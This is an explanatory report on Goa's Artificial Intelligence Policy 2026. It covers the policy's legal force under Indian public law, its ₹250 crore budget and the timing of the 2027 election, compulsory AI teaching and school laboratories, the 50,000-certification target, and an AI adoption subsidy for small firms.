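# The Goa AI Policy 2026 and its five flagship schemes

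## Goa and what an Indian state can decide about AI

The Goa Artificial Intelligence Policy 2026 is a small Indian state's plan for using AI in its offices, teaching it in its schools and helping local firms adopt it. Goa's cabinet approved the policy and five spending schemes in November 2026. The fullest public text is still the state IT department's April draft, the Government of Goa's *Goa Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy 2026* (2026), and the approved version may differ. What either version can achieve depends on Indian public law as much as on its wording, because a state government controls its own departments and budget but very little of the law on technology.

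Goa lies on India's west coast, south of Mumbai, and has an estimated 1.6 million people. The estimate comes from dividing the state's output in 2024-25, ₹112,525 crore (a crore is 10 million), by its output per head, ₹709,045, which gives 1.59 million. Both figures are from the Government of Goa's Economic Survey for 2025-26. A national census due in 2027 should give a proper count.

Goa received 10.8 million tourists in 2025, nearly seven for every resident, and all but about half a million came from within India. Tourism and hospitality account for 16% of state output and services as a whole for 47%, according to Business Standard's *Goa's AI leap* (2026). Industry, which includes construction and power supply as well as factories, is almost as large at 46%, according to the state's survey, while farming, fishing and mining make up about 6%. Adjusted for inflation, industry is larger than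 services, at 51% against 43.5%. These are early estimates that the state may still revise, but they suggest that the economy depends heavily on both sectors, so a programme for Goan workers or small firms has to suit industrial businesses as well as tourism.

Goans already handle many of their dealings with government through the GoaOnline portal. By the draft's figures, it offers more than 280 services from 41 departments and has 910,000 registered users, who have made 1.99 million transactions. That is a lot of accounts for a state of this size, though some presumably belong to firms or to people who live elsewhere, and the average is only about two transactions per account. The Economic Survey lists an AI chatbot on the portal as already launched. It is probably limited, since the draft still has a chatbot that works in Hindi, English and Konkani, Goa's official language, as a target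 for 2027.

### From a cabinet decision to money spent

A cabinet approval settles what the government wants to do. Several more steps lie between that and a subsidy in somebody's bank account.

The first is notification, which means publication in the Official Gazette, the state's journal of record. The draft's deadlines run from that day. The policy would last three years, and the IT department would have six months to publish an action plan with detailed targets. The draft also leaves the amounts in its budget lines for "formal notification". It is unclear whether Goa has notified the approved policy yet. The Government of Goa's *Maintenance of Centralized Repository of Regulatory Instruments and Periodic Regulatory Review* (2026), a notification from August, makes the state's website the central place for its acts, rules, notifications and policies, so the text should appear there.

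A policy typically promises help to some group, and the scheme guidelines that follow it set who may apply, how much they get, what they must show and who hears their complaints. The scheme that the Government of Goa (2021) issued for sugarcane growers is a fair example. It appeared in the gazette in the Governor's name, recorded the Finance Department's consent by file number and date, and made the agriculture minister the final judge of any dispute.

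Guidelines can come long after the policy. Goa adopted a startup policy in 2025 and was still adding to it in November 2026, when four new schemes brought the total to twelve, according to The Navhind Times' *Four new schemes to give fillip to startups* (2026). Schemes also lapse. One that helps Goans register intellectual property, including protected regional product names, has 2019 in its title but reached the gazette only in May 2020. In March 2026, the Government of Goa's *Assistance to register Geographical Indication (GI) and other Intellectual Property Rights (IPRs)* (2026) extended the scheme for three years, backdated to May 2025, after ten months in which its status was open.

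Government of Goa's *The Goa Delegation of Financial Powers Rules, 2008* (2008) gives the Finance Department a say at nearly every stage of spending. Every scheme needs the Finance Department's prior approval, even if the cabinet has approved the policy behind it. A department cannot spend against a sanction until the Legislative Assembly has voted the funds and the Governor has assented to the bill. If the budget contains only a lump sum for a scheme, the department cannot spend it until the Finance Department has seen and approved full details. New posts also need the Finance Department's consent, which matters for the AI policy because it calls for a chief data officer and a staffed AI authority. Under the 2008 text, the same consent is required for any contract above ₹1 crore, and for any contract above ₹20 lakh that a department negotiates or awards on a single tender.

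A cabinet decision in November complicates funding because it falls in the eighth month of India's financial year, which runs from April to March. If the budget has no line for a new AI scheme, the rules forbid departments to shift existing funds to it as a "new service" unless the Assembly specifically agrees or the government advances the money from its contingency fund. Adding money mid-year is ordinary. Herald Goa's *Goa Government Approves ₹1,061 Crore Additional Allocation for 2026-27* (2026) reports that the state authorised that further sum in September 2026.

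The Government of Goa's draft is mostly consistent with this. It leaves its financial provisions to separate Finance Department orders and has each department seek AI money through the annual budget. One looser provision gives a new AI Advisory Council under the Chief Minister the power to "approve budgets". Under the 2008 rules, budgets approved by the council must still go to the Finance Department and the Assembly, and the draft's own finance chapter describes the same process.

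### What a policy can bind

A statute is a law that the Assembly passes and the Governor signs. It can bind anyone in the state, and courts can punish those who disobey it. A policy is the cabinet's statement of how it plans to use powers it already has. The cabinet can adopt a policy without an Assembly vote, and a later cabinet can drop it just as easily.

Those existing powers are considerable inside the government. Under the allocation rules of 1987 (Government of Goa, 2023), the Governor assigns each kind of business to a department and each department to a minister. Once the cabinet adopts a policy, ministers can instruct their officials to follow it. They can also attach conditions to whatever the state pays for. A company that wants a government contract has to accept the terms of the tender, and a firm that wants a subsidy has to file the required reports. These conditions don't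 need a statute because the companies agree to them.

A state government has less freedom to impose rules on outsiders who have not agreed to them. The leading case is *Ram Jawaya Kapur v. State of Punjab* (1955), in which publishers complained that Punjab had taken over the textbook trade by executive order, without a law authorising it. India's Supreme Court sided with the state, holding that a government may run a business without first passing a statute. But it added that a government needs specific legislation to encroach on private rights. The publishers lost because they had no right to have their books chosen. A private clinic that uses AI software on its own patients would have a stronger case against an order to stop, since the order would interfere with a business it is entitled to carry on.

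The draft's scope, as written, is broader than this. The policy applies to state departments, public companies, local bodies, recipients of state grants and contracts, and private parties "voluntarily seeking benefits". An executive policy can cover all of these. But the list also includes AI systems in "critical sectors" such as healthcare, education and tourism, and does not mention who owns them. Another clause extends the policy to systems run from outside Goa that have substantial effects there. Read literally, these provisions would cover a hotel chain's booking software.

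The draft's operative provisions are narrower. Government departments and state entities must classify AI systems by risk. A prohibited system is one that Goa will not buy, use or allow in public functions under its control. The penalties are those available to a customer or donor. The state can end a contract, withhold payment, bar a supplier from future work or take back a subsidy. Suppose two hospitals in Panaji, the capital, use the same program to decide which patients to see first. The public hospital would need an approved risk assessment and a human oversight plan before switching it on. The private hospital would not need either if it takes no state money and seeks no state certificate, regardless of the clause on critical sectors.

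Goa's Assembly could close part of that gap with a statute, at least in fields that belong to the states. A policy can also have some legal force, because Indian courts have sometimes held governments to the incentives they advertise. In *Motilal Padampat Sugar Mills v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (1979), the Supreme Court made a state honour a tax exemption it had promised to a company that built a factory relying on that promise. Goa's draft offers to reimburse state tax for seven years to AI companies that open research centres with at least 50 Goan employees. If the offer remains in the approved policy and a company invests because of it, Goa may find it hard to withdraw the reimbursement.

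### What belongs to the Union

India's Constitution divides the subjects of lawmaking into three lists, one for Parliament, one for the states, and one for both. If state and national laws on a shared subject conflict, Parliament's law normally prevails. Police and public order are state subjects. Education is shared, although the states run the government schools. Communications belong to the national government, called the Union. None of the lists mentions AI, and Parliament legislates on any subject that no list covers.

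In practice, this leaves Goa in charge of its own administration, purchasing, schools and police. The Union makes the rules for protecting personal data and for online platforms, including those on labelling and removing synthetic media. The draft acknowledges that direct regulation of platforms is "a Central Government competence" and says Goa will send them advisories "requesting" faster removal of harmful fakes. Somewhat inconsistently, it also promises a state directive by 2027 with "specific obligations" for content platforms operating in Goa. Platforms could treat that directive as voluntary unless a statute backs it.

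Goa's departments must comply with the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, or DPDP Act, and the state cannot exempt them. The Act sets out when companies and public bodies may collect and use people's data in digital form, and a Union body, the Data Protection Board, enforces it. The Union issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave organisations eighteen months to meet the main duties. To help departments comply, the draft includes notices and consent systems for AI services that citizens use, a 72-hour procedure for reporting data breaches, and a senior officer to oversee these measures. Goa can set additional requirements for its own suppliers, such as disclosing any data processing abroad.

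The Union also provides money and equipment. Its IndiaAI Mission, which the Union cabinet approved in March 2024 with about ₹10,372 crore over five years, funds computing power, shared datasets, training and startups across the country. Goa's draft relies heavily on the mission. The state expects the mission's training arm to provide two data and AI laboratories in Goa's vocational colleges and polytechnics. It also expects support for 100 students a year and access to national computing capacity, which it would use instead of buying its own. This is sensible for a state of 1.6 million people, but it makes the timing of parts of Goa's policy dependent on the Union government.

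The Union has so far issued principles on AI but no statute. The India AI Governance Guidelines are voluntary and rest on the view that existing laws could deal with most harms. The Union's IT ministry appears to have first released them in November 2025, but the draft dates them to February 2026, and IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) describes them as released "earlier this year". The later date may come from the international AI summit held in New Delhi in February 2026.

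Since then the Union government has been moving towards an AI law. Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, reported in July that S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, thought India might need dedicated legislation as the risks evolved. On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. IANS reported him saying that it would deal mainly with safety and that he wanted a "techno-legal solution", meaning technical safeguards alongside legal rules. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) reported that the paper would be the foundation of the national framework. Two weeks later Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warranted a law and that consultations would begin in the coming weeks, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation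 on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), which adds that only months earlier the government had thought a general AI law unnecessary for the time being.

The paper did not appear that month. On 6 December, Hindustan Times published *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). According to the headline, MeitY, the Union's IT ministry, attributed the delay to advances in AI models. The delay came amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The ministry's reason is believable, but it could equally justify another delay next month. Goa has to write rules for its own offices without knowing what a national law would require. Its draft schedules the first formal review for 2028, and a Union bill could well arrive before then.

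## The cabinet's decision, the five schemes and the budget

Goa's cabinet approved the AI policy in November 2026 together with five flagship schemes, the spending programmes meant to carry it out. It is unclear exactly when the cabinet met, what the schemes are called, who can apply for each one, and how the government will divide the money among them. Business Standard reported on 5 November that Goa had unveiled the policy but did not mention the cabinet, so the cabinet may have met later in the month. This is weak evidence, because a short news story can easily leave out the cabinet's approval.

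The newspaper did list the policy's main offers. Up to 600 small firms would get free assessments of their readiness for AI, along with subsidised advice. Up to 50 government schools would get AI laboratories, and AI training in schools would start in the 2027-28 academic year. AI companies would be able to register faster, and the state hopes to have 50,000 people with AI certificates by 2030. These offers may not match the five schemes, because school laboratories and school training could easily share one scheme and faster registration may not need one at all. The April draft isn't a reliable guide to the five schemes either, because the government had six months to regroup its programmes before the cabinet decided.

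Four schemes under the Goa Startup Policy 2025 could be mistaken for the AI policy's five. The Navhind Times reported on 6 November that the state had added the Campus Innovation Scheme, the Promotion & Marketing Assistance Scheme, the Skill Enhancement Scheme and the Women Entrepreneur Vitality Scheme. They pay between ₹20,000 and ₹1 lakh (100,000) a year and should reach 130 startups. Some of their aims overlap with the AI policy's, such as retraining workers and attracting women entrepreneurs to new technologies, but nothing links them to the cabinet's decision on AI. If all 130 startups received the maximum, the schemes would cost ₹1.3 crore a year, against ₹50 crore for the AI policy in its first year.

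### From the AI Mission to the draft

The policy grew out of the Goa AI Mission 2027, which the government of Chief Minister Pramod Sawant presented as its roadmap for AI. NDTV's *Coastal Charm To Tech Ambition* reported that the government had "rolled out" the mission, but also that Sawant and his IT minister, Rohan Khaunte, were still asking companies and others to help draft it. The IT department counted nearly 350 IT companies and startups in the state at the time.

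By February 2026 the mission included a workshop on AI in government, a state hackathon and a chatbot for the GoaOnline portal, according to The Goan's *Goa unveils AI Mission 2027 at national summit*. Five Goan startups also showed their products at the summit. A department can arrange most of this within its normal work. Subsidising firms or putting laboratories in dozens of schools takes a larger budget and the agreement of other departments, and a cabinet policy is the usual way to get both.

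On 6 March, The Goan's *Goa begins consultations to frame State AI policy* (2026) reported that Khaunte had chaired a meeting on the policy with officials, industry bodies and academics. People from national AI programmes and technology firms joined online.

A week later, on 13 March, the Assembly debated the subject. Aleixo Reginaldo Lourenco, an Independent legislator who had backed Sawant's government after the 2022 election, had moved a private member's resolution, a non-binding motion from a legislator who is not a minister. The motion, Goa Legislative Assembly's *Comprehensive Goa State Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Tech Policy* (2026), called for AI in the school curriculum, incentives for Goan startups, and the use of AI in healthcare, farming, tourism and public services. It also sought jobs for young Goans and an "adequate budgetary allocation", including money for a semiconductor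 industry.

Khaunte told the Assembly in reply that the government was already finalising a draft policy, which would bring AI into schools and colleges and train teachers to teach it, according to The Goan's *Govt drafting AI Policy 2026; focus on AI in schools* (2026). ThePrint's *Goa govt to roll out AI, deep-tech policy in 100 days* (2026), a report from the news agency PTI, adds that he promised to notify the policy within 100 days, which would have meant publishing it in the gazette by 21 June.

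Khaunte released a draft on 29 April. The government counted this as keeping the 100-day promise in half the time, according to The Goan's *Draft AI policy released; public consultation from May 4* (2026). That count is generous, because a draft has no force and, if PTI reported the minister's words correctly, the promise was to notify the policy. The government did not even unveil the final policy until 22 October, 223 days after the debate. By then the scope had also narrowed, and the title no longer included "deep-tech", a loose term for businesses built on difficult science or engineering, such as chip design.

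### Fifteen days to comment

The IT department's press note, Government of Goa's *IT Department Releases Draft AI Policy* (2026), listed the draft's four main subjects: skills; startups and industry; investment; and governance and digital infrastructure. The department also issued Government of Goa's *Public Notice* (2026), dated 30 April. People could read the draft on three government websites from 4 May and had 15 days to respond.

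That is not long for a policy that covers schools, hospitals, police and small firms. The Union government's 2014 consultation policy asks national ministries to give the public at least 30 days to comment on draft laws. It does not bind Goa, and a state policy is not a law, but it is a reasonable benchmark.

The IT industry had more time. On 7 April, three weeks before the release, the department's director, Kabir Shirgaonkar, chaired a meeting with the Goa Technology Association to review a draft that officials had already revised. Goa Plus News' *Goa advances AI Mission under Rohan Khaunte as policy draft takes shape* (2026) reports that the head of the state's startup office and an academic working with the state's higher education council also attended. The meeting was not improper, since officials need to know whether companies would use a subsidy before they design one. But parents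 and nurses first saw the text after the industry had commented on an earlier version.

The budget amounts were still blank in May, so readers of the draft could judge whether a programme sounded useful, but not whether it was worth the money or whether the state could afford it. Lourenco's motion had asked for an adequate budget, but the consultation gave people no figure from which to judge whether the budget was adequate.

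It is unclear who sent comments, what the department changed in response, or what opposition parties and outside critics made of the policy, so the government's reply to them can't be assessed. Silence in the press would not be surprising, because an opposition has little to attack in a three-year plan for training and business subsidies until money goes missing or a programme fails to open.

At the draft's release, Khaunte also raised the more contentious idea of limiting social media for children under 16 and suggested AI-based learning tools as a better use of their time, according to PSU Watch's *Goa Govt unveils draft AI policy*. He said the government was waiting for more views and would then ask Sawant to take the proposal to the Union government, which regulates online platforms.

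### Why the launch came before the approval

The government unveiled the final policy at the Goa AI Tech Conclave on 22 and 23 October. A few days earlier, the Marathi newspaper Tarun Bharat (2026) reported in a preview of the event that Khaunte described a good response to registration from across India. National coverage followed, including Hindustan Times' *Goa launches AI Policy 2026* (2026), which, according to its headline, covered how the state would use AI in public services.

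A national newspaper reported a launch in October, but the cabinet approved the policy in November, probably because the conclave had a fixed date and the paperwork wasn't finished in time. A minister can present a document at any time, but the five spending schemes took longer because officials had to cost them, decide who qualified, and get approval from the Finance Department and the cabinet. The conclave also gave the state an audience of technology companies, which it wanted to attract. The draft had set a target of bringing at least five global AI companies to Goa, according to The Goan.

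Until the cabinet approved it, the document was a proposal from one department. Khaunte's presentation on 22 October did not oblige the education department to plan for AI laboratories, and a company that heard about subsidies at the conclave could not yet apply for one.

### ₹250 crore over three years

Business Standard reports that the policy will cost around ₹250 crore over three years, including ₹50 crore in the first, the financial year 2026-27. The newspaper gives this total for the whole policy, and it is unclear whether the five schemes account for all of it, since some of the money could go to the government's own systems or to staff.

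The first year's ₹50 crore is a small sum for the state, less than 0.2% of its 2025-26 budget of about ₹28,000 crore. In September, before the policy was final, the state authorised an extra ₹1,061.15 crore for the current year, according to Herald Goa. The ₹50 crore is less than 5% of that amount. It is unclear whether the IT department received any of the extra money.

The plan looks more substantial per person. Goa's ₹250 crore budget comes to a little over ₹500 a year for each of its estimated 1.6 million residents. The Union's IndiaAI Mission, at ₹10,372 crore over five years for about 1.45 billion people, comes to roughly ₹14 a year each. Goa plans to spend more than thirty times as much per person as the national programme. Some of that gap comes from Goa's small population, because a training portal costs about the same to build for one million people as for fifty million. The national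 total also includes computing equipment that Goa plans to share.

The most useful comparison for the ₹50 crore would be the IT department's own budget, but the figure is hard to interpret because governments often announce totals that include money they already planned to spend. If the total includes existing work, such as the portal's chatbot, the new money is less than ₹50 crore. The department's allocation in the next state budget should show whether its funding rises.

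The November approval left between four and five months of the financial year. To spend ₹50 crore in four months, the state would have to pay out ₹12.5 crore a month, starting at once. The plan implies an average of ₹100 crore a year for the remaining two years, or a bit over ₹8 crore a month. The government would therefore have to spend fastest at the start, when the schemes have no track record and may not yet have application forms.

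Money that a department does not spend by 31 March normally lapses, and the department has to ask for it again. If Goa spends ₹10 crore by then, it would need to spend ₹120 crore in each of the next two years, instead of ₹100 crore, to reach ₹250 crore in total. If it spends nothing, it would need to spend ₹125 crore in each. Losing the first year would therefore be a manageable setback, because four fifths of the money is planned for the later two years.

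Indian departments are known for a rush of spending in March, when they place orders or transfer funds to other public bodies before the money lapses. Goa's first-year accounts could therefore show most of the ₹50 crore as spent even if no student had used a new AI laboratory. The number of classrooms equipped and firms assessed by the summer of 2027 would be better evidence of progress.

### The election in early 2027

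Goa must elect a new Assembly by about mid-March 2027, when the current one's five-year term ends. From the day the Election Commission of India announces the dates, the government must follow the Model Code of Conduct, a set of rules meant to stop ruling parties from using public money to win votes. Ministers may not announce or promise new grants. Under the Commission's instructions, a scheme is not exempt simply because the government sanctioned it earlier or included it in the budget. Work already under way can usually continue, and departments can ask the Commission to approve urgent proposals.

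Governments generally obey the code even though it is not a statute, and officials are wary of signing anything that might breach it. The effect on each AI scheme depends largely on how far it has got by the day of the announcement. A contractor already installing a laboratory could probably continue, while a subsidy with no guidelines or applicants would most likely have to wait.

Before the last election, the Commission announced the dates on 8 January 2022, Goans voted on 14 February and officials counted the votes on 10 March. In 2017 the Commission announced the dates on 4 January. If it follows the 2022 calendar again and the cabinet met in mid-November, the IT department would have only about eight weeks before the code begins, and three more between the results and the end of March. In those eight weeks it would need to write the guidelines, get them through the Finance Department,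 publish them, and take and check applications. Goa has been slow to issue schemes under its other policies, so little money is likely to reach firms or schools before April.

The timing still suits the Bharatiya Janata Party-led government, which can campaign on an approved policy with a large headline figure before voters have had much chance to see whether the schemes work. This does not show that the government set the timetable around the election. It promised the policy in March, and the schemes could have been running by the autumn if it had met its own deadline.

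The election matters more for the later money. About ₹200 crore of the ₹250 crore falls in 2027-28 and 2028-29, and the new Assembly will vote on those budgets. After the 2022 election, Sawant returned to office and presented the budget on 30 March, two days before the financial year began. A re-elected government would probably keep a policy it had just campaigned on, while a different government could rename the schemes, cut them or let them run out. Even if the next government funds the plan in full, the three-year funding ends in March 2029, at least nine months before the 2030 target for certifying 50,000 people.

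## Teaching AI in schools and certifying 50,000 people

Training is the part of the policy that most Goans would experience directly. Under the Government of Goa's April draft, AI would become a compulsory subject in Classes VI to XII, for pupils aged roughly 11 to 18, from the 2027-28 school year. The state would put AI laboratories in 50 government schools and train 500 teachers. Every government officer and technical graduate would earn an AI certificate, and Goa would have 50,000 "AI-certified professionals" by 2030.

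The October version keeps these headline figures, but the wording around them may be looser. Business Standard describes AI training in schools without calling it a compulsory subject, and refers to certified "persons" where the draft says professionals, though a reporter's paraphrase could explain both differences. Other details may also have changed, since NDTV reported Khaunte saying that the government had strengthened the framework in response to public feedback. Guidelines for a training scheme don't seem to be public yet, so the draft is still the best guide to who would teach and who would certify.

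### A new subject by April 2027

In 2025 Goa moved the start of the school year from June to April for most classes from VI upwards. If it keeps that calendar, the 2027-28 year will begin about five months after the cabinet's approval and within weeks of a state election. By that deadline, the education department would need a syllabus, teaching materials in Konkani, Marathi, Hindi and English, and people to teach from them. The draft gives only "2027" as the deadline for training the teachers, so some could still be in training when lessons begin.

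A new national curriculum solves part of the problem. In October 2026 the National Council of Educational Research and Training (NCERT), the Union body that writes model syllabuses and textbooks, introduced a 20-hour course on AI and computational thinking for Classes IX to XII, according to Pudhari News' *AI curriculum classes 9 to 12*. Specialists from NCERT and two national technology institutes, IIT Madras and IIT Jodhpur, developed it. Pupils begin with AI they already use, such as predictive keyboards and music recommendations. They then learn how a computer learns from examples, train an image classifier and see how the data affects its performance. A unit on AI's mistakes covers false information and deepfakes and teaches a five-step method for checking a claim. The last two units cover privacy, including India's data protection law, and how to write prompts and correct the AI's output.

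This is a sensible course, and Goa would save a lot of time by adopting it. It doesn't cover Classes VI to VIII, but the Union education ministry announced in October 2025 that schools would teach AI from Class III in 2026-27. If that happens on schedule, Goa's plan starts a year later and three classes higher than the national one, and the state could borrow national material for the younger pupils too.

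Twenty hours is little time for a school subject, though. Over a 40-week year, it comes to half an hour a week, much less than schools give science or a language. Goa could write a longer syllabus with its own examination, or it could make the 20 hours compulsory and treat them as the whole subject. The shorter option is more likely by April 2027, and probably wiser, because a long syllabus in a fast-moving field would need frequent rewriting.

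Training 500 teachers is reasonable for the state as a whole. About 19,000 pupils sit Goa's Class X examination each year, so Classes VI to XII have around 130,000 pupils in total. That is about 260 pupils per trained teacher, or between six and seven classes of 40. At 20 hours a class, each teacher would give about 130 hours of AI lessons a year, which leaves time to teach another subject. Small village schools might still struggle to spare anyone for training.

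It is harder to tell how well the teachers will know the subject. Under the draft, they will train through IIT Goa, the State Institute of Education and NPTEL, a free online platform that the national technology institutes run. The draft also promises to build on teacher training that the higher education department has already begun, but it doesn't set a length for the course or require a test at the end. One ready-made option is SOAR, an AI programme that the Union's skills ministry launched in 2025, with three 15-hour modules for pupils in Classes VI to XII and a 45-hour module for teachers. The draft misses an opportunity by mentioning SOAR only for students in vocational colleges and polytechnics.

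### The laboratories

The 50 AI laboratories would add to the Atal Tinkering Labs, school workshops with robotics kits and 3D printers that the Union has funded since 2016. The Union grants up to ₹20 lakh for each workshop. If an AI laboratory cost the same, all 50 would cost ₹10 crore, or 4% of the policy's ₹250 crore, so a lack of money is unlikely to prevent them from being set up.

A bigger limitation is that the draft offers laboratories only to government schools, while much of Goa's secondary schooling takes place in state-funded private schools, many run by church bodies. The compulsory subject could still apply to those schools because they depend on state grants, and their pupils would then follow the same syllabus without the equipment. The lack of equipment matters less for NCERT's course, which teachers can deliver without digital devices, but that also weakens the case for treating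 laboratories as the centrepiece of school AI.

The draft requires all AI laboratories, "including school, college, and CoE labs" (a CoE is a centre of excellence, a specialised research unit), to produce a minimum number of projects each year that companies adopt. Labs that fall short face a review and could lose resources. This is a reasonable demand on a research centre with crores of public money, but it makes no sense for 12-year-olds learning what a classifier is. Enforcing it in schools would do real damage, because a headteacher who took it seriously would give the equipment to the two or three pupils who can already program.

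*The Use and Misuse of Computers in Education* (Barrera-Osorio and Linden, 2009) studied a Colombian programme that gave computers to public schools and trained their teachers. It randomly assigned 97 schools to receive the computers or go without, and found little effect on test scores. Teachers were meant to use the computers for ordinary subjects such as Spanish, but most used them to teach computing instead. The result applies only partly to Goa, because teaching computing is close to the purpose of its laboratories. But it does show that the delivery of equipment is a poor guide to what happens in the classroom. A better check would be to record how many hours a week each laboratory is used and for which classes, which would cost Goa almost nothing.

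### What happens when pupils get AI tools

The draft also proposes to negotiate cheap access to "pro-level" AI tools for school and college students, naming Gemini and Anthropic's models. There is good recent evidence on this, and it is mixed.

Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised trial in mathematics classes with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2025). Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17% worse than them on a later exam taken without the chatbot. Another group practised with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. Their practice scores rose by 127%, and the harm in the exam largely disappeared.

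*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), a study by De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank, found a clear benefit from an after-school programme in Nigeria. For six weeks, teachers guided secondary students through exercises with Microsoft's Copilot. On a test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills, students offered a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those who were not, enough to move an average student to about the 62nd percentile. Some of that gain may come from the extra hours with a teacher, as the comparison group had no after-school lessons.

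Neither trial tested a compulsory AI subject, and most such subjects are too new for anyone to have measured their results properly. The trials are still relevant to the draft's offer of discounted tools, because a subscription that pupils use alone at home looks much more like the ordinary chatbot in Turkey than the supervised sessions in Nigeria. If Goa buys access, it should buy it for lessons first and choose a version that withholds answers.

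### Officials, graduates and researchers

The draft requires government officers to earn a certificate called YUVA AI for All on iGOT Karmayogi, the Union's online training platform for civil servants. The target is to cover every department by 2027. The course is free and self-paced, and the Union said when announcing it in November 2025 that it takes four and a half hours. It's a fair introduction for a clerk who will use a chatbot to draft letters, but it can't prepare someone to judge whether a supplier's software is safe to use in a hospital.

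The promise about graduates changed between March and April. The Goan's *Govt moves to position State as AI innovation hub* reports that Khaunte told the Assembly every technical graduate would be "AI-ready" by 2028. In the draft, they would be "AI-certified" by the same year. Certification is easier to measure than readiness, and easier to provide. The draft also recommends adding AI to all undergraduate science and technology degrees from 2027-28. The state's higher education council would issue a directive, and colleges would report their compliance every year.

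These dates don't fit together well. A student who graduates in mid-2028 will have had at most one year of the new courses, and a student who enters a four-year engineering degree in 2027 will graduate in 2031. To certify everyone in 2028, colleges would have to put final-year students through a short separate course. Goa would also need the cooperation of colleges it doesn't run. According to The Goan, Khaunte named four institutions in March as partners in building an AI workforce: IIT Goa, NIT Goa, BITS Pilani and Goa Engineering College. Only Goa Engineering College belongs to the state. The IIT and the NIT are Union institutions, and BITS Pilani is private.

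It is unclear whether "technical graduate" includes people with polytechnic diplomas. It should, because polytechnics train many of the technicians in Goa's factories. According to The Navhind Times' *CM* (2026), Sawant said in late October that the state would modernise polytechnics through partnerships with companies, though he presented this as part of a wider upgrade, not as an AI scheme.

The draft also offers a scholarship fund and ten PhD fellowships a year through IIT Goa and NIT Goa. The IndiaAI Mission would support 100 students a year, half of them undergraduates and half postgraduates. A doctorate in India typically takes four years or more. Even fellows who start in 2027 would finish after the three-year policy expires, so the guidelines need to guarantee their stipends beyond that date.

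### What 50,000 certificates would mean

AI Ready Goa is a programme to certify 50,000 people, about 3% of the state's estimated population of 1.6 million. If two fifths of residents work, which is near the usual proportion in India, Goa has about 640,000 workers, and the target equals about one in thirteen of them. That is ambitious for a state where most workers have nothing to do with software.

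The yearly rate depends on what "by 2030" means. If certification starts in April 2027, Goa would need to certify about 13,300 people a year to finish by the end of 2030, or about 18,200 a year to finish before 2030 begins. The draft's timetable is unclear on this point because it lists the 2030 target under a phase that ends in March 2029. Meeting the target by then would take 25,000 a year. At the slowest of these rates, Goa would have certified only about 26,700 people by March 2029, when the funding runs out.

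The target of 50,000 would be far easier to meet if the state counted school pupils or its own employees. Three year groups of Class X pupils come to about 57,000, so a certificate at the end of the school course would meet the target without training any workers. The state also has tens of thousands of employees, whose four-and-a-half-hour course already ends in a certificate. The draft uses the word "professionals", which should exclude schoolchildren, but Business Standard's account uses "persons", which could include them. The guidelines will have to define who counts, which matters more than the number itself.

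The quotas have changed as well. The draft sets a minimum of "20% women and youth", or 10,000 people, but it is unclear whether each group needs 20% or the two share it. If they share it, 10,000 young men would meet the quota. Business Standard reports that the later version sets at least 25% for women and 30% for people under 30. That is 12,500 women and 15,000 young people, with women under 30 counting towards both. The separate quota for women is an improvement because men can't fill it, but 25% is only about half of women's share of the population. The youth quota will probably take no effort to meet, because training programmes tend to fill up with students and recent graduates.

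NASSCOM, the Indian software industry's association, would deliver the training with NIELIT, a central government institute for electronics and computing, and private online-learning companies. The content ranges from AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves, to labelling data in Konkani. The draft also promises modules for fishing communities, farm workers, health staff and gig workers in tourism, but doesn't specify exam content or a pass mark for any of them. If each module ends in a certificate, a fisher who has learned to read an AI weather advisory would count the same towards the 50,000 as an engineer who can build the system behind it. Prokerala's *Three-tier mechanism to oversee Gujarat's plan to train five lakh youth* (2026) reports that Gujarat's training plan, by contrast, separates basic, applied and advanced skills.

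A coaching network is supposed to support all this, but the draft describes it as 100 "industry experts, drawn from the pool of 500 trained teachers", which looks like a drafting error. A chemistry teacher with a few weeks of AI training may be an excellent coach for other teachers, but she isn't an industry expert. A hotel manager deciding whether to buy a booking system needs advice from someone who has installed one. Using teachers also takes up to a fifth of the trained staff away from their classes for part of the week. Goa has nearly 350 IT companies and startups, and the network could be filled without teachers if fewer than a third of them lent one person each.

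Displaying a certificate can help its holder find a job. Athey and Palikot's *The Value of Non-Traditional Credentials in the Labor Market* (2024) describes an experiment with more than 800,000 learners who had finished courses on the online platform Coursera. The researchers encouraged a random group to display their certificates on LinkedIn and made it easier to do so. A year later, in a sample of about 40,000 profiles, people in that group were 6% more likely to report a new job. Everyone in the experiment had taken a course, so the gain came from showing the certificate and not from the learning. The gain also depends on employers trusting the certificate, and they will stop trusting it if everyone can get one in a few hours.

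India has already tried counting certificates on a much larger scale in PMKVY, the Union's main short-course skills programme. The Comptroller and Auditor General, the national auditor, reported in December 2025 that about 41% of certified trainees in the placement-linked courses had found work through the programme. More than 90% of the participant records the auditors analysed had missing or plainly invalid bank details, which made it hard to confirm who had been trained or paid.

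Goa's draft would repeat this weakness. Its training indicators count the officers, professionals and graduates certified, the students supported and the teachers trained. The draft promises yearly targets for jobs in the AI sector, but nothing connects those jobs to the people who took the courses. It also schedules independent evaluations of the flagship programmes in the second and fourth years, but the policy lasts only three years, so the second evaluation would come after it ends. The state could learn far more, at very little cost, from a common test for each level and a phone survey of a few hundred certificate holders six months after they are certified.

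## Support for small firms and startups

Goa's main offer to existing businesses is a programme that would take in 200 micro, small and medium enterprises (MSMEs) a year and help them find a use for AI. In the April version, it also pays part of the cost. The Government of Goa's draft uses two names, Udyam AI and AI Disha, almost certainly for the same programme.

Under the draft, a firm must complete a free workshop, where it works out which of its problems AI could solve, before it can receive any money. It then submits a plan describing the system it wants to install and the results it expects. The state pays 25% of the capital cost of an approved plan, up to ₹10 lakh. The firm reports back after 6 and 12 months, and if it hasn't put the system to use and has no good reason, the state takes back a proportionate share of the subsidy. The draft gives priority to stock control, demand forecasting,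 process automation and customer service, and calls for Goan technology companies to do the work wherever possible.

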